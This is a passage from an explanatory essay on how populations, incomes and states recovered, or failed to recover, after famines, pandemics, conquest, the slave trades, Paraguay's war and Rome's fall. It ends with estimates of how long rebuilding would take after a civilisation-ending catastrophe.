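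Population might not recover either. In a Malthusian economy, higher incomes lead to more births, but birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. In many countries they are now too low to keep the population steady. Without a rebound like medieval Europe's, the loss of people and total output could be permanent. Income per person could also end up lower than it would have been, because a smaller population has fewer researchers to develop new technology.

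The formula also assumes that the survivors can keep everything running. That was reasonable for most of medieval Europe, where rain watered the crops and a family could work its own fields, but the historian Stuart Borsch has argued that it was not true of Egypt. Egyptian farmers depended on irrigation works that needed the same upkeep however many people survived. After the Black Death, too few were left to maintain them, so the system fell into disrepair, fields flooded and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. Real wages in Cairo fell over the following century, while those in England rose. Modern countries depend on power grids, water systems and factories that also need a minimum number of skilled workers, so a very deadly pandemic could leave them more like Egypt than England.

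## Do famines leave permanent marks?

Famines, like pandemics, kill people but usually leave fields and houses standing. *Making Famine History* (Ó Gráda 2007), a survey of famine research, defines a famine as a widespread lack of food that leads directly to extra deaths from starvation or from illnesses caused by hunger. Diseases such as dysentery and typhus usually kill more people than starvation does. Famines also sharply reduce births and drive many people to leave, so how fast a population recovers depends on whether people have children later instead and whether the migrants return.

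### Who dies and who is born later

In most famines, small children and the old die at the highest rates. Adults of childbearing age die in smaller numbers, and women survive better than men, probably because they store more body fat. How many births a population can have depends mainly on how many women of childbearing age it has, so a famine usually reduces a population's capacity to grow by less than the death toll suggests.

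*The Demography of Indian Famines* (Maharatna, 1992) summarises a 1982 account by the demographers John Bongaarts and Mead Cain of how they expected births and deaths to change during and after a famine. During the famine, badly nourished women stop ovulating, men leave home to look for work, and couples postpone their weddings. Once food returns, the birth rate rises above normal because fewer women than usual are pregnant or breastfeeding, so more can conceive, and because the postponed weddings add to the usual number. The death rate falls below normal because many of the frailest people have already died. For some years afterwards, adults in their prime make up an unusually large share of the population, which keeps births high and deaths low.

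Migration is harder to predict. Most of those who left will probably return if a drought ruined one harvest and the land is as good as before. They may stay away if the land can no longer feed them or they have found better work elsewhere.

### How long recovery takes

In 1985, Susan Watkins and Jane Menken simulated famines of different lengths and severities. According to Maharatna, they found that a population growing 1 percent a year that loses 5 percent of its people regains its old size in about five years. This estimate assumes that the famine hits all ages alike, which if anything overstates the recovery time. Recovery time depended much less on changes in the age structure than on the famine's severity and length and the population's prior growth rate.

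Even without a rebound, a population growing 1 percent a year makes up a 5 percent loss in about five years. It is then back at its old level but still 5 percent below where it would have been without the loss.

| Normal growth per year | Years to regain old size after a 5% loss | After a 10% loss | After a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 105 | 288 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 21 | 58 |
| 1% | 5 | 11 | 29 |
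| 2% | 3 | 5 | 15 |

A population returns to its old path only if it grows faster than normal for a while. Suppose a population that normally grows 0.5 percent a year loses 10 percent of its people, and growth then doubles to 1 percent. It regains its old size in about 11 years and its old path in about 21. If growth stays at 1 percent for only five years and then returns to normal, the population remains almost 8 percent below its old path, which is a level loss. A short baby boom can make up the losses from a small famine, but it would have to be enormous to make up those from a very large one.

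Repeated famines can hold a population down. A famine that killed 10 percent every 21 years would cancel out normal growth of 0.5 percent a year. Ó Gráda thinks famines this frequent were unlikely, because the worst ones have usually followed two failed harvests in a row, which rarely happens. Life expectancy was already low in ordinary years, so a population hit this often could not have sustained itself.

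Slow population growth was a more common obstacle to recovery. A famine killed 25 to 30 percent of Finland's people in the 1690s. *A Bayesian Reconstruction of a Historical Population in Finland, 1647–1850* estimates that the population had been growing by about 0.24 percent a year before the famine. At that rate, Finland would have needed 120 to 150 years to regain its old size. The growth estimate is so uncertain that the population may not have been growing at all.

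### China after the famine of 1959 to 1961

The Great Chinese Famine followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and force farmers into communes. Grain output in 1960–61 fell by more than 25 percent, a drop that *Famine in China, 1958-61* attributes to natural disasters and government policy. Estimates of the death toll range from 15 to 43 million. Our World in Data's *Do famines curb population growth?* (2018) puts the toll at 2 to 5 percent of the population.

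The birth rate fell from about 35 to 20 per thousand people. Estimates of the missing births depend on which earlier years researchers treat as normal. One demographer's method gives 25 million if the normal years are 1954 to 1957 and 20 million if they are 1955 to 1958.

The birth rate then soared, and in each year from 1963 to 1965 it was higher than in any other year of the 1950s and 1960s. Ó Gráda estimates that the extra births from 1962 to 1965 far exceeded the shortfall of 1960 and 1961, so at least some of the "lost" births were only postponed. Deaths also fell back quickly. *CEOs' early-life disaster experience and corporate earnings quality* compares China's provinces and shows that average death rates in the three years after the famine were back at the level of the three years before it, even though they had exceeded 3 percent in Anhui, Guizhou and Sichuan during the famine.

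China's official year-end figures show a population of 672 million in 1959, 659 million in 1961 and 673 million in 1962, so the population was back at its 1959 level a year after the famine ended. It is much harder to say whether it returned to its old growth path. The censuses of 1953 and 1964 counted 583 and 695 million people, an average growth rate of 1.6 percent a year. If the population had grown by 2 percent a year, about the rate between 1964 and 1982, it would have been 725 million in 1964, 4 percent more than the census counted.

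A gap of that size soon becomes hard to distinguish from other changes. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the assumed annual growth rate would create or hide a 4 percent gap within 20 years, and births per woman fell by about half during the 1970s for reasons that had little to do with the famine. Our World in Data finds almost no discernible long-run effect on China's population. That is consistent with either a full recovery or a lasting loss of tens of millions of people that researchers cannot isolate in the data.

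### Ireland after 1845

In the 1840s, a plant disease called potato blight destroyed the crop that fed much of Ireland. About a million people died, 12 percent of the population, and another million emigrated within a few years. Ireland's population kept falling after the famine ended, unlike China's.

| Census | Population of the island of Ireland |
|---|---|
| 1841 | 8.2 million |
| 1851 | 6.6 million |
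| 1911 | 4.4 million |
| 2021 (Northern Ireland) and 2022 (Republic) | 7.1 million |

The loss lasted partly because the blight persisted. Most harvest failures come from bad weather, which may improve the next year. Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, calls the blight's arrival an ecological disaster that made a return to the old conditions impossible. Food aid could keep people alive for a season, but it couldn't restore the cheap, reliable potato crops that had let many families live on tiny plots. He therefore thinks emigration was a particularly suitable form of relief, although the poorest couldn't afford the fare and the government seldom paid it.

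After the famine, births in Ireland outnumbered deaths by enough for the population to recover, but emigration more than cancelled the increase. Our World in Data reports that 4.18 million people left between 1851 and 1900. The population fell by only about 2.1 million over those years, so births must have exceeded deaths by roughly 2.1 million. If nobody had left and the numbers of births and deaths had not changed, the population would have passed its 1841 level by about 1900.

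It is less clear how much of that emigration the famine caused. Our World in Data argues that later economic and social changes explain most of the depopulation. Many Irish people were already leaving before 1845, and many still left long after the danger of famine had passed, when living standards were much higher. On this view, they left mainly because Britain and America offered better work.

A famine could also have a lasting effect if fear of another one led people to have fewer children. Some Irish people married later or not at all after the 1840s. But married couples kept having many children, and natural increase was highest in the areas the famine had hit hardest, so fear of another famine is a poor explanation for the population's decline.

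The famine may still have prolonged the decline as well as starting it. Emigrants who fled could pay for relatives to follow them, which made later departures cheaper and less frightening. If that effect was large, the famine helped cause departures decades later, even by people seeking higher wages. Ó Gráda calls the famine a demographic tipping point. Ireland's population had grown quickly for nearly two hundred years before it, and shrank or stood still for at least a hundred years afterwards.

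Ireland's population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to 4.4 million in 1911, but the size of the loss relative to its pre-famine path depends almost entirely on how much growth one assumes without the famine. The population had grown about 1.2 percent a year from about 5 million around 1800, and extending that rate gives about 19 million people in 1911. Growth had already slowed to about 0.5 percent a year in the 1830s, however, and extending that rate gives about 12 million. Neither figure allows for the increase in emigration that would have happened even without the famine.

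### Why income and population give different answers

Ireland's income per person rose substantially in the decades after the famine, and people lived better than their grandparents had. But its population has still not returned to the 1841 level.

After the famine, as after the Black Death, fewer people shared the land, but this Malthusian pattern probably explains only part of Ireland's later improvement. Alan Fernihough and Ó Gráda compared conditions in 2,387 Irish parishes before the famine and found that the most crowded land tended to have the poorest people, but that the effect was modest. In 1841, 36 percent of people lived in the worst class of housing. Ó Gráda reports that the estimated share would have been 34.8 percent if the population had stayed at 5 million. If crowding explained so little of Ireland's poverty, losing people can't by itself explain most of the later improvement.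 The blight had also made the land less productive, so the survivors did not inherit the same resources.

Average income can also rise without anyone becoming richer. Suppose half of a group of 100 people earn 50 each and the other half earn 150 each, for an average of 100. If a famine kills ten of the poorer half, the average rises to almost 106, although every survivor earns the same as before. Famines kill mainly the poor, so this effect probably explains some of the rise in income per person after a famine.

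Emigration also makes a famine's lasting effects harder to measure. When a labourer left County Mayo and earned more in Boston, Ireland's population and total output fell, and the higher wage did not appear in Ireland's income per person. Population figures therefore count emigration only as a loss, even if it made most emigrants better off, and income per person leaves out both the emigrants and the dead.

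China's income recovered along with its population. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person fell by about a fifth during the famine and regained its 1958 level around 1965. Whether measured by population or income, China returned to its old level within a few years. The main difference is that few Chinese people could emigrate, so the children of the baby boom stayed and the population grew.

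### Lasting harm to survivors

Famine survivors can suffer lasting harm even when national totals recover. Meng, Qian and Yared write that famines reduce survivors' quality of life for decades. The clearest evidence is in children's growth. About a third of the people of Leningrad (now St Petersburg) died in the famine caused by the German blockade during the Second World War. Ó Gráda reports that boys aged 10 to 13 there were about 8 centimetres shorter in 1945 than boys of the same age in 1939. Children who survived the Great Chinese Famine also grew up shorter than they otherwise would have.

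Studies of the Dutch famine of 1944–45 and the Chinese famine found that people whose mothers went hungry while pregnant had higher risks of conditions including schizophrenia and heart disease much later in life. These studies are more convincing than ordinary comparisons between poor and rich families because food shortages hit people according to when and where they lived.

Other studies found no lasting effect on lifespan. Finnish children born before or during the famine of the 1860s were more likely to die before age 17, but Song (2007) notes that the famine did not seem to affect their death rates as adults. A study of people exposed to the Dutch famine found no effect on survival up to age 57. One possible reason is that famines kill the weakest children first. The survivors were healthier than average to begin with, which can hide the harm the famine did to them.

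Adults may suffer lasting harm too. *Mothers facing greater environmental adversity experience increased costs of reproduction* used family records covering 250 years in rural Finland to compare women who lived through the 1860s famine at different ages. According to the review *The Legacy of the Great Hunger*, the study found that women of childbearing age during the famine lost about half a year of life expectancy for each child they had. Women who were younger or older at the time, or who never experienced the famine, had no such loss.

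Harm of this kind barely shows in national income, even when millions of people suffer it. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* assumes that 40 million people born in China were exposed to the famine in the womb. If all of them had survived, they would have made up about 4 percent of China's 1,008 million people in 1982. If the exposure had also lowered their adult earnings by a tenth, average income would have been only about 0.4 percent lower.

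## Which catastrophes did the affected societies never recover from?

Most of the wars, pandemics and famines covered so far left the survivors on their own land, usually under their own government. Four other catastrophes are reputed to have done worse damage: the collapse of the Indigenous population of the Americas after 1492, the slave trades out of Africa, Paraguay's war against its neighbours from 1864 to 1870, and the end of Roman rule in western Europe. In these cases it matters who or what recovered, because a region can regain its population and exceed its old output under new owners and rulers even if the society that suffered the catastrophe never returns.

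### The Americas after 1492

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them up in every possible combination. The median total was 60.5 million people in 1492, and half of the totals fell between 45 and 78 million. About 6 million Indigenous people were left in 1600, a fall of 90 percent.

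Koch and colleagues gave every estimate the same weight, whatever its quality. Some of the low estimates rely on the first colonial censuses, although Mexico's first full census came in 1568, almost fifty years after the Spanish arrived. Some of the high ones rely partly on assumed rates of loss. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns, for example, applied the rate of loss in one Mexican valley to all of central Mexico. Published estimates of the loss across the hemisphere therefore range from 31 to 96 percent.

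Evidence from individual regions supports the high end. In the Inca heartland of Peru and Bolivia, the population fell from perhaps 9 million to about 670,000 by 1620, a loss of 93 percent. In the Jemez province of what is now the southwestern United States, archaeologists found that the population fell 87 percent within a century of contact.

Researchers also link changes in vegetation to the loss of people after contact at seven of 14 sites in Central and South America where old pollen shows human influence. Koch and colleagues estimate that trees and shrubs took over 56 million hectares of abandoned farmland, an area about the size of France. But farming increased at four of the 14 sites, and people had left the other three before 1492. Pollen can confirm that people abandoned fields across a wide area, but it can't show whether the population fell by 70 or 90 percent.

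One epidemic rarely kills 90 percent of a population, and Koch and colleagues attribute the total loss to repeated epidemics. At least eight major diseases arrived, and a new disease often killed about 30 percent of the people it reached. Eight successive losses of 30 percent would leave about 6 percent of the original population. War, forced labour and hunger also killed people and left the sick without care. Some researchers suspect that low genetic diversity made Indigenous people more vulnerable, but there is no evidence that this caused the higher death rates.

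The decline continued for centuries in some places. Dobyns estimated that the Indigenous population reached its lowest point in central Mexico in 1650, at 1.5 million, and in North America in the 1930s, at 490,000.

The total population of the Americas was back at 60 million by about 1850, but many of them were descendants of European settlers and enslaved Africans. Estimates of Latin America's Indigenous population today range from roughly 40 million to almost 60 million, depending largely on who counts as Indigenous. On the highest estimates, the Indigenous population may be near its old level after five centuries, but it is still far below its old growth path. World population has grown about nineteenfold since 1500, and the same growth from 60.5 million would have produced more than a billion people.

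The Aztec and Inca states never returned, and Indigenous people lost control of most of their land. Millions still speak Quechua, Nahuatl and the Maya languages, so some of these societies survived the loss of their states.

### The African regions that the slave trades drained

Between 1400 and 1900, traders shipped about 12 million enslaved people across the Atlantic and another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) notes that these figures exclude people who died in the raids or on the way to the coast. He cites the historian Patrick Manning's calculation that by 1850 Africa's population was only half what it would have been without the trades.

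This loss came from slower population growth instead of a sudden crash. About 85 percent of the captives left after 1700, according to the totals by century in Nunn (2011), *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa's Slave Trades*. If the whole shortfall built up between 1700 and 1850, population growth was nearly half a percentage point a year lower than it would otherwise have been.

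Nunn mainly asked whether the slave trades still make African countries poorer. Shipping records show which port people left from but not where raiders had captured them, so he also used records such as plantation lists and court papers, which give the ethnic group of more than 80,000 people taken across the Atlantic. If a port's records listed four captives from the coastal country for every one from the country inland of it, he assigned a fifth of that port's slave exports to the inland country.

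Across 52 African countries, those that lost the most people to the slave trades relative to their land area were the poorest in 2000. In one estimate, a country of average income ($1,249 per person) would have been about 50 percent richer if its losses had been one standard deviation smaller, a typical difference between countries. This assumes that the slave trades caused the whole income gap.

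Nunn argues that traders took the most people from prosperous places, not places that were already poor. The areas that later lost the most people were the most densely populated in 1400, which usually indicates prosperity. The Portuguese traded with the Kongo kingdom because it had a central government, a currency and markets, while people in Gabon drove slave traders away by force. But Nunn's population figures for 1400 come from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, whose early numbers are largely guesses.

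Nunn also used distance to test whether the slave trades caused lower incomes. Planters grew sugar in the Caribbean because of its climate, so an African region's distance from the Caribbean affected how many people traders took but should not otherwise have affected its later income. He measured each country's distance to the nearest major market or port in each of the four trades, predicted its slave exports from those distances, and compared incomes with the predictions. The link between slave exports and lower income was at least as strong as in the simple comparison. Outside Africa, distance from the slave markets had no clear relationship with income, as one would expect if distance affected African incomes through the slave trades.

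Distance predicts slave exports poorly. Economists usually want a score of at least 10 on the standard test of such predictions, and Nunn's range from 1.8 to 4.6. In one version of his analysis that controls for geography, the data are compatible with an effect of any size in either direction. His distance results therefore add only modest support to the historical evidence.

Bottero and Wallace (2013), in *Is There a Long-Term Effect of Africa's Slave Trades?*, extended the comparison back in time and found that the link between slave exports and income was close to zero in 1960 and became clearly negative only in 1970. Nunn argues that the link appeared then because the slave trades had weakened African states, which mattered most once those states became independent. Bottero and Wallace found evidence against this explanation when they looked at slave raiding outside Africa. A loss that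 appears within ten years, after a century with no visible effect, could also have more recent causes.

The slave trade may also have done lasting harm by making people less trusting. In 2011, Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that people from ethnic groups that had suffered more raids trusted others less. FORRT's replication database page, *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, lists two successful replications. But Zanella (2025), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, could reproduce the result only with the original survey round, and some central findings did not hold in later rounds. Berggreen and Gokmen (2024), in *Heterogeneous Effects of the Slave Trade on Mistrust in Africa*, found the effect only in societies that had themselves practised slavery, and traced it mainly to groups near the trans-Saharan route. This is odd, because Nunn and Wantchekon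 had studied the Atlantic and Indian Ocean trades.

According to What We Owe the Future's *Persistence a critical review* (2023), neighbouring countries resemble one another, so 52 countries provide less evidence than 52 unrelated cases would. The review predicts that future studies of this kind will find that a one-standard-deviation difference in some past event changes present outcomes by about 0.11 standard deviations. Nunn's simple comparisons give 0.36 to 0.62 standard deviations. The slave trades may have been worse than most events in such studies, but Nunn's estimate is probably still too high.

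There is older and more direct evidence that states collapsed. Raiders were kidnapping people in the Kongo kingdom by 1514, and in 1526 its king complained to Portugal that they were taking even his own relatives. The Joloff Confederation in Senegambia broke into five smaller kingdoms. Courts began to punish crimes with enslavement, which gave rulers a reason to convict people.

Africa's population eventually recovered from the slave trades, and since the mid-twentieth century it has grown faster than any other continent's. Most of the old states did not return. Some evidence suggests that the slave trades still lower incomes today, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the loss of people and states.

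### Paraguay after 1870

Paraguay lost a war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay that lasted from 1864 to 1870. In *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, Whigham and Potthast (1999) used a newly found census from 1870 to estimate how many people had survived. They added 25,000 to 50,000 people to the census count of 116,351 to account for villages that had not reported, and concluded that Paraguay had lost 60 to 69 percent of its population. No other modern country is known to have lost so large a share of its people in a war.

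Reber, in *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"*, replied that the census raised more questions than it answered. She had earlier estimated the loss at 8.7 to 18.5 percent. Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations About "New Insights Into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, argued that officials in a ruined country must have missed many people, and preferred a January 1873 census that counted 221,079. Whigham and Potthast, in *Refining the Numbers*, replied to both critics that they had never meant their figures to be definitive.

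Whigham and Potthast's percentages imply that Paraguay had roughly 420,000 to 455,000 people before the war. If so, Kleinpenning's preferred census implies a loss of about half. That census counted 221,000 people, up from about 150,000 less than three years earlier. Births can't explain that increase, so either the first census missed many people or many refugees came home. If the pre-war population was 12 percent smaller, Whigham and Potthast's range would fall only to about 55 to 65 percent. On these figures, a loss of half to two-thirds is more likely than the much smaller loss Reber estimates.

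*Revisão e algumas contribuições ao debate da demografia paraguaia* reports Whigham and Potthast's estimate that Paraguay's population grew by about 1.7 percent a year between 1792 and 1846. At that rate, Paraguay would have needed about 40 years to recover from losing half its population, and 55 to 70 years to recover from the larger loss that Whigham and Potthast estimate. The war killed far more men than women, so the country was better able to replace its losses than the death toll suggests.

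If Paraguay's population had kept growing at its prewar rate of 1.7 percent a year, it would have reached about 6.2 million in 2022. That year's census counted 6.1 million, so by this measure the population is back on its old path. But most of South America grew faster, partly through immigration. Brazil's population rose about twentyfold between its 1872 and 2022 censuses. Similar growth would have given Paraguay nearly 9 million people, so its population may still be about 30 percent short.

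The state also survived. Paraguay lost territory to Brazil and Argentina, and Brazilian troops stayed until 1876, but each of the two preferred an independent Paraguay to one that the other controlled. In the 1880s the government sold most of its public land, much of it to foreign companies. There isn't enough evidence to support Paraguay's reputation as a country that never recovered. It is one of South America's poorer countries today, but reliable figures for its output begin only in the twentieth century, so nobody can say how much of that is due to the war.

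### The western Roman provinces

The western half of the Roman Empire broke up during the fifth century. As invaders and rebels took over provinces, above all North Africa, the government lost the taxes that paid for its army. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476.

Historians call this a collapse mainly because of what happened to the state and the economy. *The risk of climate ruin* quotes the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By this he means that central control weakens, people specialise less and trade shrinks, which can happen without many deaths.

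The number of deaths is very uncertain. McEvedy and Jones's atlas puts Europe's population at about 36 million in 200, 26 million in 600 and 36 million again around 1000. On these figures, Europe lost a little over a quarter of its people and took eight centuries to regain its old level. The figures are guesses, and they include large areas that Rome never ruled. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, note that the western countryside had been losing people long before imperial power collapsed. The Plague of Justinian began in 541, more than sixty years after the last emperor in Italy had fallen, although Nielsen quotes a claim that it weakened the empire and let invaders overrun its borders.

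Cities and trade give clearer evidence. Rome may have had a million people in the second century and only tens of thousands by the late sixth. It did not reach a million again until the 1930s. In Britain, towns emptied, coins went out of use and potters stopped using the wheel. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues from such remains that Britain's economy became simpler than before the Romans arrived.

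Other historians, following Peter Brown, describe the period as a transformation. Latin, the Church and much of Roman law survived, and Roman landowners served the new kings. Conditions varied by region. Italy kept much of its Roman administration under its Gothic kings and suffered its worst destruction when the eastern emperor tried to reconquer it in the sixth century. Skeletons suggest that people in much of western Europe grew taller after imperial rule ended, perhaps because each family had more land and paid less tax.

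These accounts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the empire's people from its state. The people of the western provinces mostly stayed where they were, and by the later Middle Ages their descendants had a larger population and better technology than the empire had. But no later ruler reunited all of the empire's territory. The eastern half survived for almost another thousand years.

### How often crises end in lasting loss

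Famous cases can't show how common lasting loss is. The historian Daniel Hoyer, the complexity scientist Peter Turchin and their group built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), which covers 168 crises over several thousand years. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority ended in massive loss of life, the failure of important institutions, civil war or complete collapse. A few societies escaped with mild damage, and some of those then became more stable and prosperous than ever.

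This doesn't mean that most crises cause permanent loss. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) measures a crisis's severity by counting how many of 13 bad outcomes occurred, such as uprisings, assassinations and mass deaths. A society could suffer many of them and still be thriving a century later. Its database also includes only societies that got into serious trouble, so it can't show how often societies avoid it.

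Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, found that the outcomes of crises are uncorrelated. For example, knowing that a crisis led to civil war doesn't help predict whether it also led to an epidemic. They conclude that there is no typical crisis, which is a reason to doubt any simple rule for telling which catastrophes societies can recover from.

Riris and colleagues measured recovery using radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over the past 30,000 years, assuming that more dated remains from a period mean more people. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. At the end of 86 percent of them, activity was still below its starting level, though in 40 percent it had regained at least nine-tenths of that level.

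The 86 percent doesn't measure permanent loss, because Riris and colleagues treated a downturn as over once activity returned to the range they expected from a growth curve fitted to the region's whole record. A population could meet that test while still below its starting level, and then keep growing. They also fitted the curve to the years after each downturn, so a permanent loss would lower the curve they used to judge recovery. The data do indicate that recovery usually took generations and that a new downturn often began before it was complete.

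### What separates these cases from the recoveries

The table compares the four cases with three catastrophes from which the survivors largely recovered.

| Catastrophe | People lost | How long the blows continued | State afterwards | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas after 1492 | About 90% by 1600 | More than a century | Destroyed | Settled and took the land |
| African slave trades | Perhaps half, relative to the old path, by 1850 | Up to five centuries | Often broke up | Paid for more captives |
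| Paraguay, 1864–70 | Probably half to two-thirds | Six years | Survived | Took territory, then left |
| Western Roman provinces | Perhaps a quarter | Generations | Broke up | Settled as rulers |
| Western Europe after 1347 | About 40% | More than two centuries | Mostly survived | Little |
| West Germany and Japan after 1945 | Roughly 4% (Japan) to 10% (Germany) | Under a decade | Rebuilt under occupation | Wanted recovery |
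| China, 1959–61 | 2 to 5% | Three years | Survived | Little |

Seven cases can't prove what causes lasting loss, especially since some are on the list because they are famous for it. They can still show that a proposed cause isn't enough on its own, or isn't necessary.

The size of the shock doesn't predict which societies recovered. Paraguay probably lost a larger share of its people than Europe did in the Black Death, yet its population recovered sooner. The western Roman state disappeared even though the region probably lost a smaller share of its people than Paraguay or Europe did. Size matters mainly because the population stays small for longer after a larger loss. At growth of 0.5 percent a year, a population needs about a century to make up a loss of 40 percent and about 460 years to make up one of 90 percent. In the Americas, this slow recovery gave colonists ample time to settle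 the land.

Repeated shocks did much of the damage in the Americas and Africa, but western Europe recovered from a plague that returned for more than two centuries. Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them more fully. They suggest that survivors learned from each downturn, but the result may partly reflect how they measured frequency. They divided the number of downturns a region had experienced so far by the length of the latest one, so a shorter latest downturn makes the measured frequency higher. Shorter downturns are probably also shallower, which would produce a link even if nobody learned anything.

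Repeated catastrophes seem to be worst when each one makes the next more likely. Nunn describes how this happened in the slave trades. People needed guns or iron weapons to protect themselves from raiders, and European traders supplied weapons in exchange for slaves, so people captured their neighbours to trade for weapons. Plague survivors, by contrast, had more land and higher wages after each outbreak, and those gains did not make the disease more likely to return. Countries that keep relapsing into civil war are closer to the pattern of the slave trades than to that of the plague.

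Outsiders who stayed and gained better explain why some societies never recovered, but what they gained from also matters. Colonists in the Americas wanted the land, so an Indigenous recovery would have competed with them. Slave traders profited as long as the raids continued. By contrast, the United States wanted strong allies in West Germany and Japan, while the Soviet Union stripped East Germany's factories. China shows that conquerors who stay don't always prevent recovery. The Manchus conquered it in the seventeenth century and ruled until 1912, and its population grew to several times its earlier size because the Manchus lived on taxes from Chinese farmers and had no reason to replace them. The new kings in western Europe also gained from prosperous subjects, but the Roman economy declined anyway, so something other than the rulers' interests must explain that decline.

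The idea that societies fail to recover because their institutions are destroyed fits Rome best. The empire's taxes paid for a professional army, which protected the provinces that paid the taxes. Once enough provinces were gone, the remaining taxes could not support the army, and the army could not protect the remaining provinces. The new kings mostly paid their soldiers with land. Most of western Europe's governments kept working through the Black Death, and Paraguay kept a state. This explanation is partly circular, because the loss of the state is part of what needs explaining. It is more informative about population and income, which can recover without the old state, as they did in western Europe.

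Hoyer and colleagues (2023) think societies are most vulnerable to shocks when living standards are falling, too many wealthy people are competing for too few positions of power, and the government is short of money. England and France both faced a cold climate, failed harvests and epidemics in the seventeenth century, and both had political upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s. Between 1789 and 1870, France had a series of revolutions, while England, where these social pressures were lower, avoided them. Hoyer and colleagues have not yet measured how strong this effect is, and it is easy to find signs of weakness in a state once we know that it fell. Their theory also can't explain much of the loss in the Americas, where diseases killed people under strong and weak governments alike.

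The absence of outside help is the weakest of these explanations. Western Europe recovered from the Black Death without any, and China recovered from its famine with very little. American aid could have paid for only a small part of West Germany's rebuilding. Help probably speeds up recovery where survivors control their own land and government, but in the Americas and the African regions that lost the most people, the outsiders with the means to help were mostly profiting from the damage.

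## Could civilisation recover from a catastrophe larger than any on record?

Every recovery covered so far began with most of humanity still alive. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could in principle kill a far larger share of the world's people than the Black Death did, in every region at once. Researchers disagree about whether the survivors would eventually rebuild.

### MacAskill's confidence and Beckstead's doubts

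The philosopher William MacAskill argued in his book *What We Owe the Future* that even very severe catastrophes are unlikely to derail civilisation permanently. He has since put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95 percent, even if 99.9 percent of people died, leaving 8 million. Part of the case for recovery is that the Black Death did little harm to technological progress, as A Happier World notes in a video based on the book's chapter on collapse.

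In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead, who worked on catastrophic risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, guessed that civilisation would probably recover from an event that killed hundreds of millions of people, but thought the chance of failure was large enough to take seriously. He doesn't think we can learn much from the plague, because Europe in 1347 had no rapid scientific progress for it to interrupt. The world wars and the 1918 influenza did strike during a period of rapid progress, but by his figures each killed about 5 percent of humanity or less, and no past event has tested a modern economy with much heavier losses.

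Beckstead also argues that nobody understands modern progress well enough to predict what would stop it, and the historians he consulted disagreed with each other. David Christian thought that some very general developments, such as learning to use fossil fuels, were almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. He pointed to four parts of the world that had little contact with one another but developed along similar lines at different speeds. Joel Mokyr thought that Europe's scientific culture, with its experiments and its willingness to question authority, was unusual, and that without it no country would have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. Beckstead compares us to someone looking after a sapling who has little experience of saplings and no idea how they work. That person couldn't be confident that the sapling would still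 become a great redwood after losing 40 percent of its branches.

Science needs experienced researchers, students who can learn from them in person, and institutions that pay for the work. Beckstead thinks these are concentrated in fairly few places. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could therefore set science back far out of proportion to its death toll.

MacAskill and Beckstead disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by recovery. MacAskill's 95 percent is the chance of regaining today's technology at any time in the future, even if civilisation never returns to its old path. Beckstead asks whether civilisation would still achieve most of what it otherwise could have. A society that regained today's technology under a permanent dictatorship would count as a recovery for MacAskill but not for Beckstead. Both estimates rest largely on judgement. Baum, Armstrong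 and colleagues noted in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019) that earlier writing on such questions generally lacked careful empirical study.

### How Rodriguez estimated the wait

In 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez tried to calculate how long rebuilding would take. She did the work for the Forethought Foundation with guidance from MacAskill, so it is not independent support for his view. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and said she had come to think technological stagnation was somewhat more likely.

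She starts from a world where the survivors have lost both industry and farming. In a companion piece, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, she argues that enough people would probably survive to keep the species going. She expects farming to return within years, because several regions invented it independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago.

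Whether industry would return is harder to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrialising. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that encouraged invention. A single case doesn't settle how likely industrialisation is, since British methods spread around the world before another region had time to industrialise separately.

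Rodriguez assumes that a farming society has the same small chance of industrialising every year. In her best guess, industrialising takes 10,000 years on average, roughly the time from the first farms to the first factories. In her pessimistic case, an industrial revolution as early as ours had only a 10 percent chance, so the average wait is about 90,000 years.

Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, so she divides these waits by a speed-up made up of five parts.

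| What would change the pace | Speed-up | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times | The easiest fuels and ores are gone, but tools, engines and scrap remain |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times | Many libraries would survive |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times | Hygiene and simple medicine would keep more people alive |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times | The scientific method and respect for property could outlast the collapse |
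| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times | Some survivors might blame technology for the disaster |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times | |

She says she added the parts, but multiplying them gives her total of 3 to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by this range gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by it gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

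These ranges are for the average wait, so an actual wait could be much longer. If the chance of industrialising is the same every year, there is a 5 percent chance of waiting more than three times the average, which would be about 99,000 years if the average were 33,000.

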